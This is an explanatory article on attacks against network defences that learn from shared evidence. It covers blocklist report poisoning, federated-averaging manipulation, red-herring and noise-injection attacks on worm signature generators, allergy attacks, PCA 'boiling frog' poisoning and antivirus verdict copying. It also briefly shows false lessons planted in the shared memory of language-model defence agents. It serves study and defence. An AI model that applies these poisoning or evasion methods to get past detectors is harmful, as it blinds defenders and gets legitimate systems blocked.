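# Manipulating AI network defences that learn from each other

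## How network defences learn from one another, and how that can be abused

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors network traffic or machines and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. The idea dates from the early 1980s, when James Anderson proposed looking for break-ins in computers' usage records. Dorothy Denning later described one of the first working models. Organisations run these systems alongside firewalls, which block traffic by rule, and antivirus programs, which inspect files. Operators often connect the three so that an alarm from one automatically causes another to block an address or quarantine a file.

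*Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) divides detectors by method. A signature-based system compares network activity with a list of known attack patterns, so it works well on attacks that have already been described and poorly on new ones. An anomaly-based system builds a model of the network's normal behaviour, today usually by machine learning, and flags departures from it. This catches some new attacks but produces more false positives (harmless things flagged as hostile), because normal behaviour keeps changing. For example, if a company moves its nightly backup to the afternoon, the detector may flag the unfamiliar traffic. The opposite error, a hostile thing passed as harmless, is a false negative.

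A defender working alone often has too little evidence for either method. Nobody can write a signature for an attack before somebody has seen it, and a learned model depends on the examples it trained on. Busnel and Lavaur point out in their 2025 tutorial, *Federated Learning and Network Security*, that deep learning needs large and often labelled collections of traffic, which organisations rarely have. Attackers also reuse their tools. A program that guesses passwords on one server goes on to try many others, so the defenders of those servers can prepare if they receive the first server's log in time. This is a strong reason to pool evidence, but each member then acts on evidence it did not gather and usually cannot check.

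### Four things that defenders share

Antivirus companies and researchers exchange verdicts on files. Someone uploads a suspicious program to a threat-intelligence platform, which collects such files, and antivirus signatures label it as malicious or harmless. Developers then train malware classifiers on the labelled files. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, uses this arrangement as an example because the person uploading the file may be the attacker. Some companies have also copied one another's verdicts outright.

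Defenders also report hostile addresses to AbuseIPDB, a public database of internet addresses that its users have accused of abuse. In one sample record, a server in the United States reports an address in a Chinese data centre for trying to log in as a non-existent user called "oracle". Anyone with an account can look that address up before accepting a connection from it.

When raw records are too sensitive to share, defenders can share model updates instead. In this method, called federated learning, a hospital and a bank might each train the same detector on their own traffic and send only the resulting updates to a server, which combines them into one model. Each organisation receives a detector that has learned from both sets of traffic, without seeing the other's traffic.

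Language-model agents, which use a large language model to plan steps and call software tools, allow a looser kind of sharing. An agent can investigate an alarm and write its conclusion to a memory that other agents read. Suppose one agent writes that bursts of connections from the backup server at two in the morning are routine. The next agent that sees such a burst closes the alarm immediately. It may do the same when the burst is a thief copying the customer database, or when the lesson was false.

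### From one failed login to a blocked address

A single failed login shows how the address database, AbuseIPDB, collects observations. A stranger tries to log in to a server over SSH, the standard protocol for remote administration, under a user name that does not exist. The server logs the time, the name and the source address. Fail2Ban, a program that scans logs for repeated failures and bans the addresses behind them, picks up the log entry and sends a report to AbuseIPDB, for which it has a ready-made configuration.

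Labelling happens in the same step, and no analyst needs to look at any of the report. The report includes category numbers, in this case those for password guessing and SSH, with the matching log lines as a comment.

The service then combines all reports about an address into a score from 0 to 100, which expresses its confidence that the address is malicious. According to AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the base value is the natural logarithm of the number of distinct reporters, and reports lose weight as they age. A logarithm rises fast and then flattens: going from 10 reporters to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Somebody with a thousand false accounts therefore gains little from the last few hundred, though the first dozen still buy a good deal. (The sample record of the "oracle" login, from 2018, has a score of 100 with a single report from a single user in the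 preceding 90 days. That is hard to square with the rule. Presumably older reports also counted, or the sample predates the present formula.)

Account holders can download a list of the worst-scoring addresses, up to 10,000 on a standard account and 500,000 on a premium one. A firewall that loads the list blocks traffic from every address on it, even if an address has never contacted that firewall's network.

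The operators know that this chain can carry false evidence. AbuseIPDB keeps addresses with scores below 25 off the list, so that a few reporters cannot influence a subscriber's network, and recommends a threshold of 75 to 100 for outright blocking. AbuseIPDB's *Reporting Policy* bars reports of attacks whose source address is probably forged. It excludes all UDP traffic, because the sender of a UDP packet can put any return address on it. Attacks over TCP can be reported only if both sides completed an opening exchange of messages, which a forger normally cannot do because the replies go to the forged address. The policy also forbids users to report an address merely because it already has a bad score in the database, since one early accusation could then lead to many reports that look independent.

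These rules help against honest mistakes and forged packets, but much less against a reporter who lies. A report consists of an address, a category, a time and a free-text comment, and nothing in it proves that the login took place. In one of AbuseIPDB's code samples, the entire comment is "hacker!"

### The arithmetic of joint training

Federated learning follows the same chain but passes along numbers instead of log lines. Busnel and Lavaur describe a loop of five steps: the server sends out an initial model, each participant trains it on its own traffic, the participants upload their versions, the server combines them, and it sends the combined model back to everyone for the next round.

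The usual aggregation rule, the formula for the combining step, is federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it at Google with mobile phones in mind, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe it as the most widely employed. When every participant trains in every round, it reads:

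$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, the list of numbers that determine its output, $t$ counts the rounds, and $K$ is the number of participants. Participant $k$ starts from the shared model $w_t$, trains it on its own data, and sends back the model $w_{t+1}^{k}$. Participant $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over all participants. The new shared model is thus the mean of the participants' models, weighted by how much data each holds.

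Each participant trains its model by ordinary gradient descent. For each small batch of examples $b$, it replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ measures the model's error on the batch, $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. All participants must begin a round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a poor result when the models had started from different random values, but a model better than either when they had started from the same values.

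In an invented case, three sites hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They send the values 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 for one model parameter, and the server computes 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.34. If the smallest site dishonestly sends 50 instead of 1.0, the shared value becomes 5.24. That site holds only a tenth of the data, but it can move the parameter to any value because a single extreme entry can shift a mean without limit. If the server doesn't verify the number of examples each site reports, a site can also inflate its weight. The scheme is attractive because the data stay at each site, but this also prevents the server from checking an update against the traffic that supposedly produced it. McMahan and colleagues mention participants that send corrupted updates as a practical problem, but put it outside the scope of their work.

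### Where the attacker stands and what the attacker wants

An attacker can target a sharing group from two positions, each of which lets them influence different things. An outside attacker is not a member and can only send traffic, files or text that members will observe. A malicious participant, called "Byzantine" in the technical literature, is a member that the attacker owns or has compromised.

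| Shared item | What an outside attacker controls | What a malicious participant controls |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on files | The file | The verdict |
| Reports of addresses | The traffic, and part of the log line it leaves | The whole report, true or invented |
| Model updates | Some of the traffic that members train on | Every number in its own update |
| Written lessons | Logs, messages and pages that an agent reads | The lesson itself |

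An outsider has less influence, but it is still significant. In the failed login above, the stranger typed the word "oracle", and the report carried it into a public database. Outsiders usually can't control the label, however. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks with this limitation "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker crafts the file but somebody else's antivirus signature determines its label.

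How hard it is for an outsider to become a participant depends on the group. On a public reporting service, anyone with an account can participate. Joint training among organisations is more selective because the members are usually institutions that know each other, so an attacker would more likely have to break into one of them.

From either position, the attacker may want the defenders to miss an attack. Liu and colleagues describe attackers who alter their traffic or tamper with training data so that a detector classifies hostile traffic as benign.

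The reverse aim is to make the defence act against legitimate systems. An attacker can cut off a competitor's mail server without attacking it directly, by causing thousands of firewalls to block its traffic. This is deliberate triggering, in which the defence's own response does the damage. A milder version floods analysts with false alarms until they stop reading them. Busnel and Lavaur list this "alert fatigue" among the possible results of a manipulated shared model.

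Attackers also want to learn how the defences work, mostly to prepare for other attacks. Sending trial inputs to a detector and recording its answers can be enough. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and they cite researchers who got past Proofpoint's email protection by training an imitation of it and studying the imitation. Sharing makes this reconnaissance easier, because attackers can use the same lookup that defenders use for suspicious addresses to check whether anyone has reported the address they are working from.

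### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning means feeding a learning system false or crafted material so that what it learns serves the attacker. Evasion means disguising an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing what the model has learned.

Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can poison the attack detectors in industrial plants. Sensor readings drift as a plant ages, so operators retrain the detectors on data from daily operation. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining teaches the detector to accept them, so it later misses a real attack with the same readings. Vassilev and colleagues also describe evasion of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored without mathematics or access to the training data,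 mostly by cropping, masking or blurring pictures.

The difference between evading a detector and poisoning its model matters more when defenders share models. An attacker who disguises a phishing page has to fool each detector the page meets. Poisoning puts the error in the model before the attack begins, and every site that has downloaded the model is affected until somebody finds the bad contribution and retrains. Backdoor attacks combine the two methods, since the attacker plants a hidden rule during training and later presents the input that triggers it.

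The reports that feed a blocklist serve as its training data, although a blocklist has no training stage in the strict sense. A false report poisons the list much as a false example poisons a model. An attacker can sometimes evade a blocklist just by moving to a new address.

### What is in use

Live firewalls already block addresses on a large scale based on pooled reports. CrowdSec makes a detection engine that pools its users' alerts. Its *A Year of Digital Resilience* (2025) reports 26 million blocked attacks a day from 1.5 million attackers, and a 65% rise in connected engines over the year. These are the company's own figures, and most of those attacks may have failed even without a block. Internet service providers now make up 70% of the ten networks with the most attack activity, where hosting companies used to make up 80%. An address at a service provider often passes from one household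 to another, so a block can remain after the attacker has stopped using the address and affect a bystander instead.

Verdicts on files are also in everyday use. Vassilev and colleagues treat labelling malware by antivirus signature as a realistic setting for an attack, but don't measure how widespread this labelling is.

Joint training of intrusion detectors is still mainly research. Busnel and Lavaur list unsolved problems that any deployment would face. The main one is that organisations differ in their traffic, their security products and sometimes the design of their models, and plain averaging does not work when the designs differ. Experiments rely on public data. *EdgeDetect* (2026), a recent design for federated detection, used a traffic dataset from 2017. Liu and colleagues report a shortage of realistic federated datasets, so good results in published tests are weak evidence of how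 a working federation would perform.

Shared memory among defensive agents is the least settled approach and is still at the prototype stage. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) consider defences for single language models, such as prompt screening, well established, but research on the risks that arise when several agents interact "largely exploratory".

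## Early self-training defences: worm signatures and traffic baselines

In the early 2000s, computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone opening a file, spread faster than analysts could write signatures against them. Researchers therefore built systems that generated signatures automatically from live traffic. Early systems such as Honeycomb, Autograph and Earlybird looked for a long string of bytes that kept recurring in suspicious traffic. Polymorphic worms evade these systems by scrambling their code differently in every copy, so that no long string recurs.

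In 2005, Newsome, Karp and Song responded with *Polygraph*, which generates signatures that combine several short strings. A worm can scramble most of itself, but it must keep the few bytes it needs to exploit a flaw in a particular program. One worm used in later tests attacked Apache web servers. Each copy needed an ordinary web request, two lines beginning "Host:", and two fixed bytes in the second of those lines, but the rest could be random.

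### From suspicious traffic to a blocking rule

Polygraph starts with a classifier that puts each flow, the data one machine sends another over one connection, into a suspicious or innocuous pool. The sorting rules are crude. Honeycomb treats everything sent to a honeypot, a decoy machine with no legitimate users, as suspicious. Autograph watches for addresses that scan a network for open machines, then collects whatever those addresses send.

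The generator next extracts tokens, byte strings that many suspicious flows share, and builds a rule from them. Polygraph can build three kinds. A conjunction signature matches any flow that contains all the tokens, and a token-subsequence signature also requires them in a fixed order. A Bayes signature gives each token $t_i$ a score,

$$\lambda_i = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid \text{suspicious})}{P(t_i \mid \text{innocuous})},$$

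which is high when the token is common in the suspicious pool and rare in the innocuous one. The firewall adds up the scores of the tokens in a new flow and blocks the flow if the total exceeds a threshold. Polygraph sets the threshold so that the rule matches no more than a small, fixed share of the innocuous pool.

One signature generator can serve many networks because it sends its signatures to every subscribing firewall. But it learns from traffic that anyone can send, including the worm's author.

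### Worms that carry red herrings

In 2006 the same three researchers, Newsome, Karp and Song, attacked their own system in *Paragraph*. They gave the defender a perfect classifier, so that only real worm flows entered the suspicious pool. The attack still worked, because the worm's author controls what else each copy contains.

In the "dropped red herring" attack, every copy of the worm initially carries 400 useless strings along with the bytes it needs. The conjunction learner finds these strings in every sample and includes them all in the signature. The worm then leaves out one string, and all new copies pass because the signature requires every string to be present. Once defenders catch such a copy and issue a corrected signature, the worm leaves out another string, and so on up to 400 times.

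Newsome and colleagues simulated how far a worm spreads during this delay. They assumed a million vulnerable machines, a worm that picks addresses at random from about 4.3 billion, and a defence that monitors 1,000 addresses. On average the worm tries 4.3 million addresses for each monitored one it hits, and in that time it infects about a thousandth of the remaining vulnerable machines. If the defenders need five samples, as they might for an ordinary polymorphic worm, they stop it after it has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. If they need 400, it infects 330,000, or 33%. These results are optimistic for the defenders, because the simulation assumed that each new signature reached every firewall instantly.

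Dropping strings on cue requires the worm to find out when a new signature has appeared. A randomised version avoids this. Each copy includes each of $\alpha$ useless strings with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ of the strings have turned up in every sample by chance and so stand in the signature. A new copy is caught only if it happens to carry all of them, so the expected share of copies that escape is

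$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}.$$

With 400 strings and $p = 0.995$, about 242 remain in the signature after 100 samples and 70% of new copies escape. The researchers checked the formula on a real exploit against a small web server, ATPhttpd. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which could hold 400 two-byte strings without making it longer. The measured error rates matched the prediction.

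Hamsa, a rival generator from 2006, resisted this version much better. It stops adding tokens once a signature produces few enough false positives, so it leaves out most of the useless strings, and only 5% of copies escaped under the same settings. An attacker who can also add noise to Hamsa's suspicious pool can still force it through repeated rounds of correction.

The Bayes signature tolerates red herrings too, because extra incriminating strings only raise a worm's score. Newsome and colleagues devised the "correlated outlier" attack against it. The attacker picks strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests, say 5%, and puts some of them in each copy of the worm. The learner then scores all of these strings as suspicious, so a legitimate request that contains the full set scores higher than the worm, which carries only part of it. Wherever the defender sets the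 threshold, and however many samples the learner trains on, the firewall either passes every copy of the worm or blocks that kind of legitimate request.

Spam filters that use the same statistics have the same weakness. A spammer could fill messages with phrases typical of job offers, and a filter trained on those messages might start to discard real offers. The researchers doubted that an ordinary spammer would profit from this attack if each one had to be tailored to a single person.

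### A fake companion for every worm

In the same year, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues attacked Polygraph through its classifier in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*. Whenever their simulated worm sends a copy of itself to a machine, it also sends a harmless fake to the same machine. A honeypot records both, and a scan detector does too because they come from the same scanner. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a suspicious pool that was 80% noise, but the noise in their tests was not designed to mislead it.

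Polygraph tries to separate worms from noise by clustering. It repeatedly merges the two groups of flows whose shared tokens would produce the fewest false positives, so it tends to merge groups that have long, unusual strings in common. The fake contains none of the bytes needed for the break-in, but it repeats several random strings from the worm copy it travels with. Those strings are longer than the two fixed bytes that all the worms share, so Polygraph tends to pair each worm with its own fake rather than with another worm. The resulting signature describes one copy of the worm and will match no later copy.

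For the Bayes signature, the fakes also carry fragments of text from ordinary web requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in about 12% of the traffic. That string contains six overlapping nine-character tokens. Each token gets a modest score, but a real request from that version of Firefox contains all six and collects all their scores. In one test with a single fake per worm, the highest threshold that still caught the worm blocked 11.74% of the innocuous flows, and any higher threshold missed every copy of the worm.

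Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They trained it on five worm copies with one or two fakes each, and on about 100,000 real web requests from an academic network. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack spoiled each kind of signature. A Bayes signature counted as spoiled if it blocked more than 1% of harmless traffic while still detecting the worm.

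| Text fragments in the fakes | Fakes per worm | Conjunction | Token-subsequence | Bayes | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forwarded-For", "Modified-Since" (45 runs) | 1 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 100% | 44.4% |
| | 2 | 88.9% | 73.3% | 100% | 62.2% |
| "Cache-Control", "Range: bytes" (20 runs) | 1 | 65% | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| | 2 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 85% |

The last column matters most, because one good signature of any type is enough to stop the worm. With one fake per worm, the attack spoiled all three types together in fewer than half of the runs. The paper's claim that 50% noise defeats Polygraph most of the time is therefore true of each signature type on its own, with one exception, but not of all three together. With two fakes per worm, the attack spoiled all three together in most runs.

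The two groups disagreed about the remedy. Newsome and colleagues suggested dynamic taint analysis, which follows incoming data through a running program and raises an alarm if the data take control of it. A fake never takes control, so it would not enter the suspicious pool. Perdisci and colleagues objected that such monitoring worked mainly for worms that attack applications, not for those that attack the operating system, as Sasser and Zotob did. It also slows a server considerably. Even where it works, it keeps out only fakes, because the red herrings travel inside real worms, which any accurate classifier will admit to the pool.

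### Allergy attacks

A bad signature can also do damage by blocking legitimate traffic. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack with this aim, named after the immune system's reaction to harmless substances. The attack is a clear case of deliberate triggering. A reader's summary from the following year, *Paper 4* (2007), attributes the weakness to many generators detecting an attack by one method and writing the signature by another, so the signature need not include what made the flow suspicious.

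An attacker could, for example, exploit Autograph's sorting rule to cut customers off from a shop's checkout page. The attacker scans enough unused addresses on a network to be classed as a scanner, then sends ordinary requests for the checkout page to web servers on that network. Autograph puts these requests in the suspicious pool because they come from a scanner. Its signature generator finds that they all contain the page's address and writes a signature that blocks requests for it. This blocks customers too, because the signature doesn't check whether the sender has been scanning. Attackers later did much the same to antivirus products, using crafted files instead of web requests.

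One safeguard is to test each new signature on a stored collection of normal traffic and discard it if it matches too much of that traffic. In a 2007 follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that this does not solve the problem if normal traffic has certain characteristics, which are common in practice. They presented two further allergy attacks that such a collection cannot stop. They also proposed a way to measure the damage, based on PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links that point to them.

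Age is one weakness of any stored collection. Polygraph uses an old recording as its innocuous pool so that a new worm cannot already be in it. But a page that the shop published last week isn't in it either, so a signature that blocks the page would pass the test. An old recording can also contain a patient attacker's traffic. Newsome and colleagues point out that someone who has not yet found a flaw to exploit can send harmless traffic full of chosen strings, wait until it is in the recordings, and use the strings later in a correlated outlier attack.

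### Limits on any signature learner

*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) adapted results from learning theory to the whole class of generators that extract patterns, and showed that these attacks did not merely exploit bugs in particular programs.

Their model is a game played in rounds. In each round, the attacker presents a byte string, and the generator classifies it as malicious or harmless, then learns the correct label and may revise its signature. The true signature is a conjunction of $n$ tokens. For each of these tokens, the attacker has prepared a "reflecting set" of $r$ tokens, including the true one, that appear to the generator equally likely to belong to the signature. This gives $r^n$ possible signatures, and the attacker chooses strings so that the generator learns as little as possible from each mistake.

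The table gives the number of mistakes the attacker can force. The last column shows this number for a signature of three tokens with ten candidates for each, using base-2 logarithms.

| Kind of generator | Mistakes the attacker can force | With $n = 3$, $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | $n \log r$ | about 10 |
| Randomised, on average | $\tfrac{1}{2}\, n \log r$ | about 5 |
| Allowed no false positives | $n(r-1)$ missed attacks | 27 |
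| Allowed no false negatives | $r^n - 1$ false alarms | 999 |

The last two rows differ so much because an attack string reveals more about the true signature than a harmless string does. An attack string must contain every token of the true signature, so each missed attack narrows the search considerably. A harmless string shows only that one combination was wrong. Venkataraman and colleagues compare learning from harmless strings to learning what a flower is by looking only at things that are not flowers. An operator who insists on never missing an attack therefore gives the attacker many chances to get legitimate traffic blocked.

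The assumptions mostly favour the defender. All labels are correct, the true signature never changes, and the generator can use any kind of rule. The attacker knows which features the generator examines but not necessarily how its operators have tuned it. Under these conditions the generator eventually converges, and the Winnow algorithm makes at most about $n(\log r + \log n)$ mistakes, not far above the minimum for a deterministic learner. If the attacker can change the signature or corrupt the labels, even this guarantee no longer holds.

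The harm from ten mistakes depends on how many machines the defenders lose in the meantime. In the simulation above, they lost about a thousandth of the remaining machines per sample, so ten mistakes would be bearable. But an attacker can force far more mistakes if they can prepare larger reflecting sets or if the generator is allowed only one kind of error.

The bounds weaken when malicious and normal traffic have little in common. Venkataraman and colleagues measure this by the overlap ratio $d$, the fraction of the signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For a common family of rules that add up weighted features, the attacker can force only $\log_{1/d} r$ mistakes. In the example, if $d$ is one half, that is between three and four mistakes instead of ten. So pattern extraction may work well for an exploit that looks like nothing else on the network, provided few or no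 samples are mislabelled.

The proof applies to any generator that learns from features the attacker can alter, which plausibly includes language-model agents that write detection rules from attackers' traffic. One alternative is to learn from something the attacker can't alter, such as the flaw in the program. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) derives the signature from that flaw instead of from the bytes of the attack. Such a signature matches every input that exploits the flaw, however the worm disguises itself, and red herrings don't affect it because they play no part in the break-in. The drawback, as Newsome and colleagues note of this kind of analysis, is that the monitoring machines have to run the vulnerable software. A byte-matching monitor only needs access to network traffic.

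### Baselines that follow the traffic

Other defences of the period detected anomalies in traffic volume. Operators regularly retrained them on recent data to keep up with legitimate growth, which gave attackers an opportunity to influence what the defences learned.

In the simplest case, a detector raises an alarm when traffic exceeds 1.2 times last week's mean. Traffic starts at 100 units and would stay there without interference, but an attacker adds enough to raise the total by 15% each week. We assume that traffic is constant within each week.

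| Week | Traffic | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | 115 | 120 |
| 2 | 132 | 138 |
| 3 | 152 | 159 |
| 5 | 201 | 210 |
| 10 | 405 | 422 |

After ten weeks, traffic is about four times its starting level ($1.15^{10} \approx 4.05$), and no alarm has sounded. In week 11 the alarm level is 485 units, so the attacker can stop sending filler and direct a flood of 380 units at a victim, on top of the 100 units of legitimate traffic, without setting off the alarm. In week 1 the detector would have caught any flood above 20 units.

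Also comparing traffic with a fixed starting point would expose this attack. An alarm set at 1.5 times the week 0 level would go off in week 3. But the same alarm would go off at a business whose legitimate traffic had grown by half. Operators would therefore have to decide whether to accept the new level, and the attack would succeed only if they accepted it.

### Hiding a flood in the normal pattern

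Large networks used a more refined baseline, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed in 2004. It rests on principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Traffic on a network's links tends to rise and fall together, in the morning and at night for instance, so a handful of patterns can account for most of the variation. The detector raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic fits none of them:

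$$\left\lVert \left(I - PP^{\top}\right)\left(y_t - \bar{y}\right) \right\rVert^2 > Q.$$

Here $y_t$ lists the traffic volume on every link at time $t$, and $\bar{y}$ is its average over the training period. The columns of $P$ are the main patterns, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Multiplying by $PP^{\top}$ gives the part of the traffic that the patterns explain, so the expression measures the size of the rest, called the residual. $Q$ is a threshold calculated from the training data.

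In a network with two links, traffic on both normally rises and falls by equal amounts. An attack adds 10 units to the first link only. The normal pattern explains 5 units on each link, which leaves a residual of 5 and −5, with a squared size of 50. This exceeds the threshold $Q$ of 30, so the detector raises an alarm. But if an attacker has spent the previous week making the first link fluctuate more, so that the learned pattern has it changing twice as much as the second, the same attack leaves a residual of 2 and −4, with a squared size of 20. If $Q$ is still 30, the detector doesn't raise an alarm.

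Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tried this on data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. They measured traffic on 54 links every five minutes and used four principal components. Their attacker controls one of the 12 sites and wants to launch a denial-of-service attack, overwhelming a target with traffic sent along a particular route. A worm's author needs no such foothold in the defended network.

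During the week before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. PCA models how traffic varies, so the chaff has to be uneven. A simple method randomly adds either nothing or a fixed amount at each measurement. A better one adds more chaff when the site's own traffic is above its average, but the attacker has to monitor that traffic.

On clean data the detector missed 4% of the floods. With the better method, chaff that raised the average traffic along the route by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase took it to 24%. The attacker did better still by adding chaff gradually, which Rubinstein and colleagues called the "boiling frog" strategy. Raising the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave a 50% chance of evasion. If the increases compound, they total about 16%. This is much less than the fourfold rise in the arithmetic example, because the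 attacker only had to tilt the learned patterns rather than raise a whole baseline.

These numbers come from one network and one detector. Even without an attacker, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found PCA hard to tune in practice when they examined a week of traffic from Abilene and from the European research network Geant in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007). The 4% starting rate may therefore be a poor guide to other networks. The direction of the effect is a safer conclusion than its size, because the direction follows from how PCA chooses its patterns.

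Adding more principal components did not protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaces ordinary PCA with a robust way of estimating the normal patterns. Ordinary PCA measures variation by variance, which squares each deviation, so a few large bursts of chaff can dominate. Robust methods use measures that extreme values hardly affect, such as the median size of the deviations. If five measurements deviate from the centre by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 units, the mean square is 4.4 and the median is 2. If an attacker raises the last deviation to 20, the mean square jumps to 83.6 but the median stays at 2. The robust detector resisted poisoning much better than ordinary PCA, and it also raised fewer false alarms when both had trained on poisoned data. An attacker who can influence more than half of the measurements can still move the median.

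### Later work on drifting detectors

Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) also used slow poisoning against network coordinate systems in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, first presented in 2009. Computers use these systems to estimate the delay between them without measuring every pair. Anomaly detection was meant to keep false positions out.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) is a theoretical study of slow poisoning. The detector it analyses keeps a running average of normal traffic, the centroid, and flags anything too far from it. The paper derives the attacker's best strategy and sets bounds on its success, both when the attacker controls all the traffic and when they control only some of it. It also considers a defender who limits the rate of false positives.

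A detector is harder to poison if it keeps more of its old data. Suppose the centroid is the mean of $n$ points and the detector raises an alarm at distance $R$. The attacker repeatedly adds a point just inside that distance, always on the same side. If the detector keeps every point it has accepted, each addition moves the mean less than the one before, and after $m$ points the total shift is about $R \ln(1 + m/n)$. Moving the centroid by $3R$ then takes about 19 times as many points as the detector began with. If the detector keeps only the latest $n$ points, about $3n$ are enough. However, keeping old points also makes the detector slower to accept real changes in traffic, which are the reason for retraining it.

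By 2012, poisoning attacks had reached more general learning methods. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes earlier poisoning studies as confined to simple anomaly detectors and extends the attack to support vector machines, a widely used kind of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. For three other detection methods, the dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of harmless-looking samples an attacker would need before a given attack passes as normal. These estimates, which it checks against the numbers actually needed on standard test data, let an operator judge in advance whether a detector is robust enough to use.

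## Antivirus companies that copied each other's verdicts

Researchers carried out the worm-signature attacks on their own test systems. Between about 2009 and 2013, unknown people used similar methods against commercial antivirus products, delivering their files through the services the companies use to help one another.

The best known of these services is VirusTotal, which started in 2004 and later became part of Google. Anyone can upload a suspicious file, and VirusTotal runs it through dozens of antivirus scanners and returns their verdicts. In exchange, the antivirus companies receive new malware samples. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes this exchange as the service's original idea. If only some scanners flag a file, VirusTotal sends copies to companies whose scanners may have missed it. Companies also swap samples directly and license each other's scanning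 engines.

Few of these files reach a human analyst. Examining one malicious program thoroughly can take hours or days, according to Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *ClarAVy*, and by 2010 a virus lab might receive tens of thousands of samples a day. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, described how their employer, Microsoft, handled the volume with an automated system. It collected samples, examined and ran them, looked up the verdicts of other companies' scanners, decided which files were malicious, and wrote signatures for them. Other companies' verdicts take almost no effort to obtain, so it is tempting to rely on them heavily.

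### Why many verdicts can amount to one

Suppose each of five scanners wrongly flags one clean file in a hundred. If they work independently, all five will wrongly flag about one clean file in ten billion, so five matching verdicts are close to proof. If four of them copy the fifth, all five will wrongly flag one clean file in a hundred. Someone who sees only the list of verdicts can't tell which case applies.

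The names that scanners give a file can sometimes reveal copying. In March 2010, Panda Security published a harmless program that checks whether a customer's Panda product can reach the company's servers. Panda's scanner flags it on purpose. On 20 March, the scanner of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, began to flag it as "Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl", although it was unrelated to the Bredolab malware family. Panda Security listed 22 more scanners that flagged the program by mid-May. Of these, 14 called it Bredolab, and two even kept the suffix "djl". Companies that independently mistook the file for malware would be unlikely to all pick the same wrong family. The correction spread much more slowly than the mistake. Kaspersky Lab withdrew its signature by early June, but a reader who rescanned the file later that month found 18 scanners still flagging it.

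Verdicts also agree for more ordinary reasons, such as shared engines. *MalDICT* (2023), a set of malware datasets, includes 11 products that use the BitDefender engine to varying degrees. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues found groups of VirusTotal scanners so strongly correlated that users should not treat them as independent. They also found scanners that did not analyse submitted files in depth and easily produced false positives. Joyce and colleagues therefore built their labelling tool to count matching labels from related products as one vote, but they admit that some of the correlation remains poorly understood.

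### Twenty clean files

A few weeks before Panda released its test program, Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment on this problem. Its staff created 20 clean files, added a fake detection for 10 of them to the company's own scanner, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again over the next few days. After ten days, other companies' scanners flagged all 10 of the files with fake detections, and as many as 14 companies flagged the same file.

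Later accounts differ on who made the files. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, credited a German computer magazine, while Reuters credited Kaspersky Lab. *On the way to better testing*, the original post on Kaspersky Lab's research blog, Securelist, shows that there were two experiments. In 2009, the magazine made one clean file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test with 20 files of its own.

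The result is less clear than it sounds. The 10 files without a fake detection could have served as a control group, but the post gives no result for them. Its author, Kaspersky Lab analyst Magnus Kalkuhl, conceded that aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb that flag unusual-looking programs, probably caused some of the detections. Researchers at the rival company ESET objected in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had flagged all of them, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner.

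ESET also pointed to a report that at least two scanners had begun to flag a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings. It raised the possibility that those scanners had learned from the fake detections to treat the compiler's output as suspicious, in which case the error had spread to programs that nobody had mislabelled.

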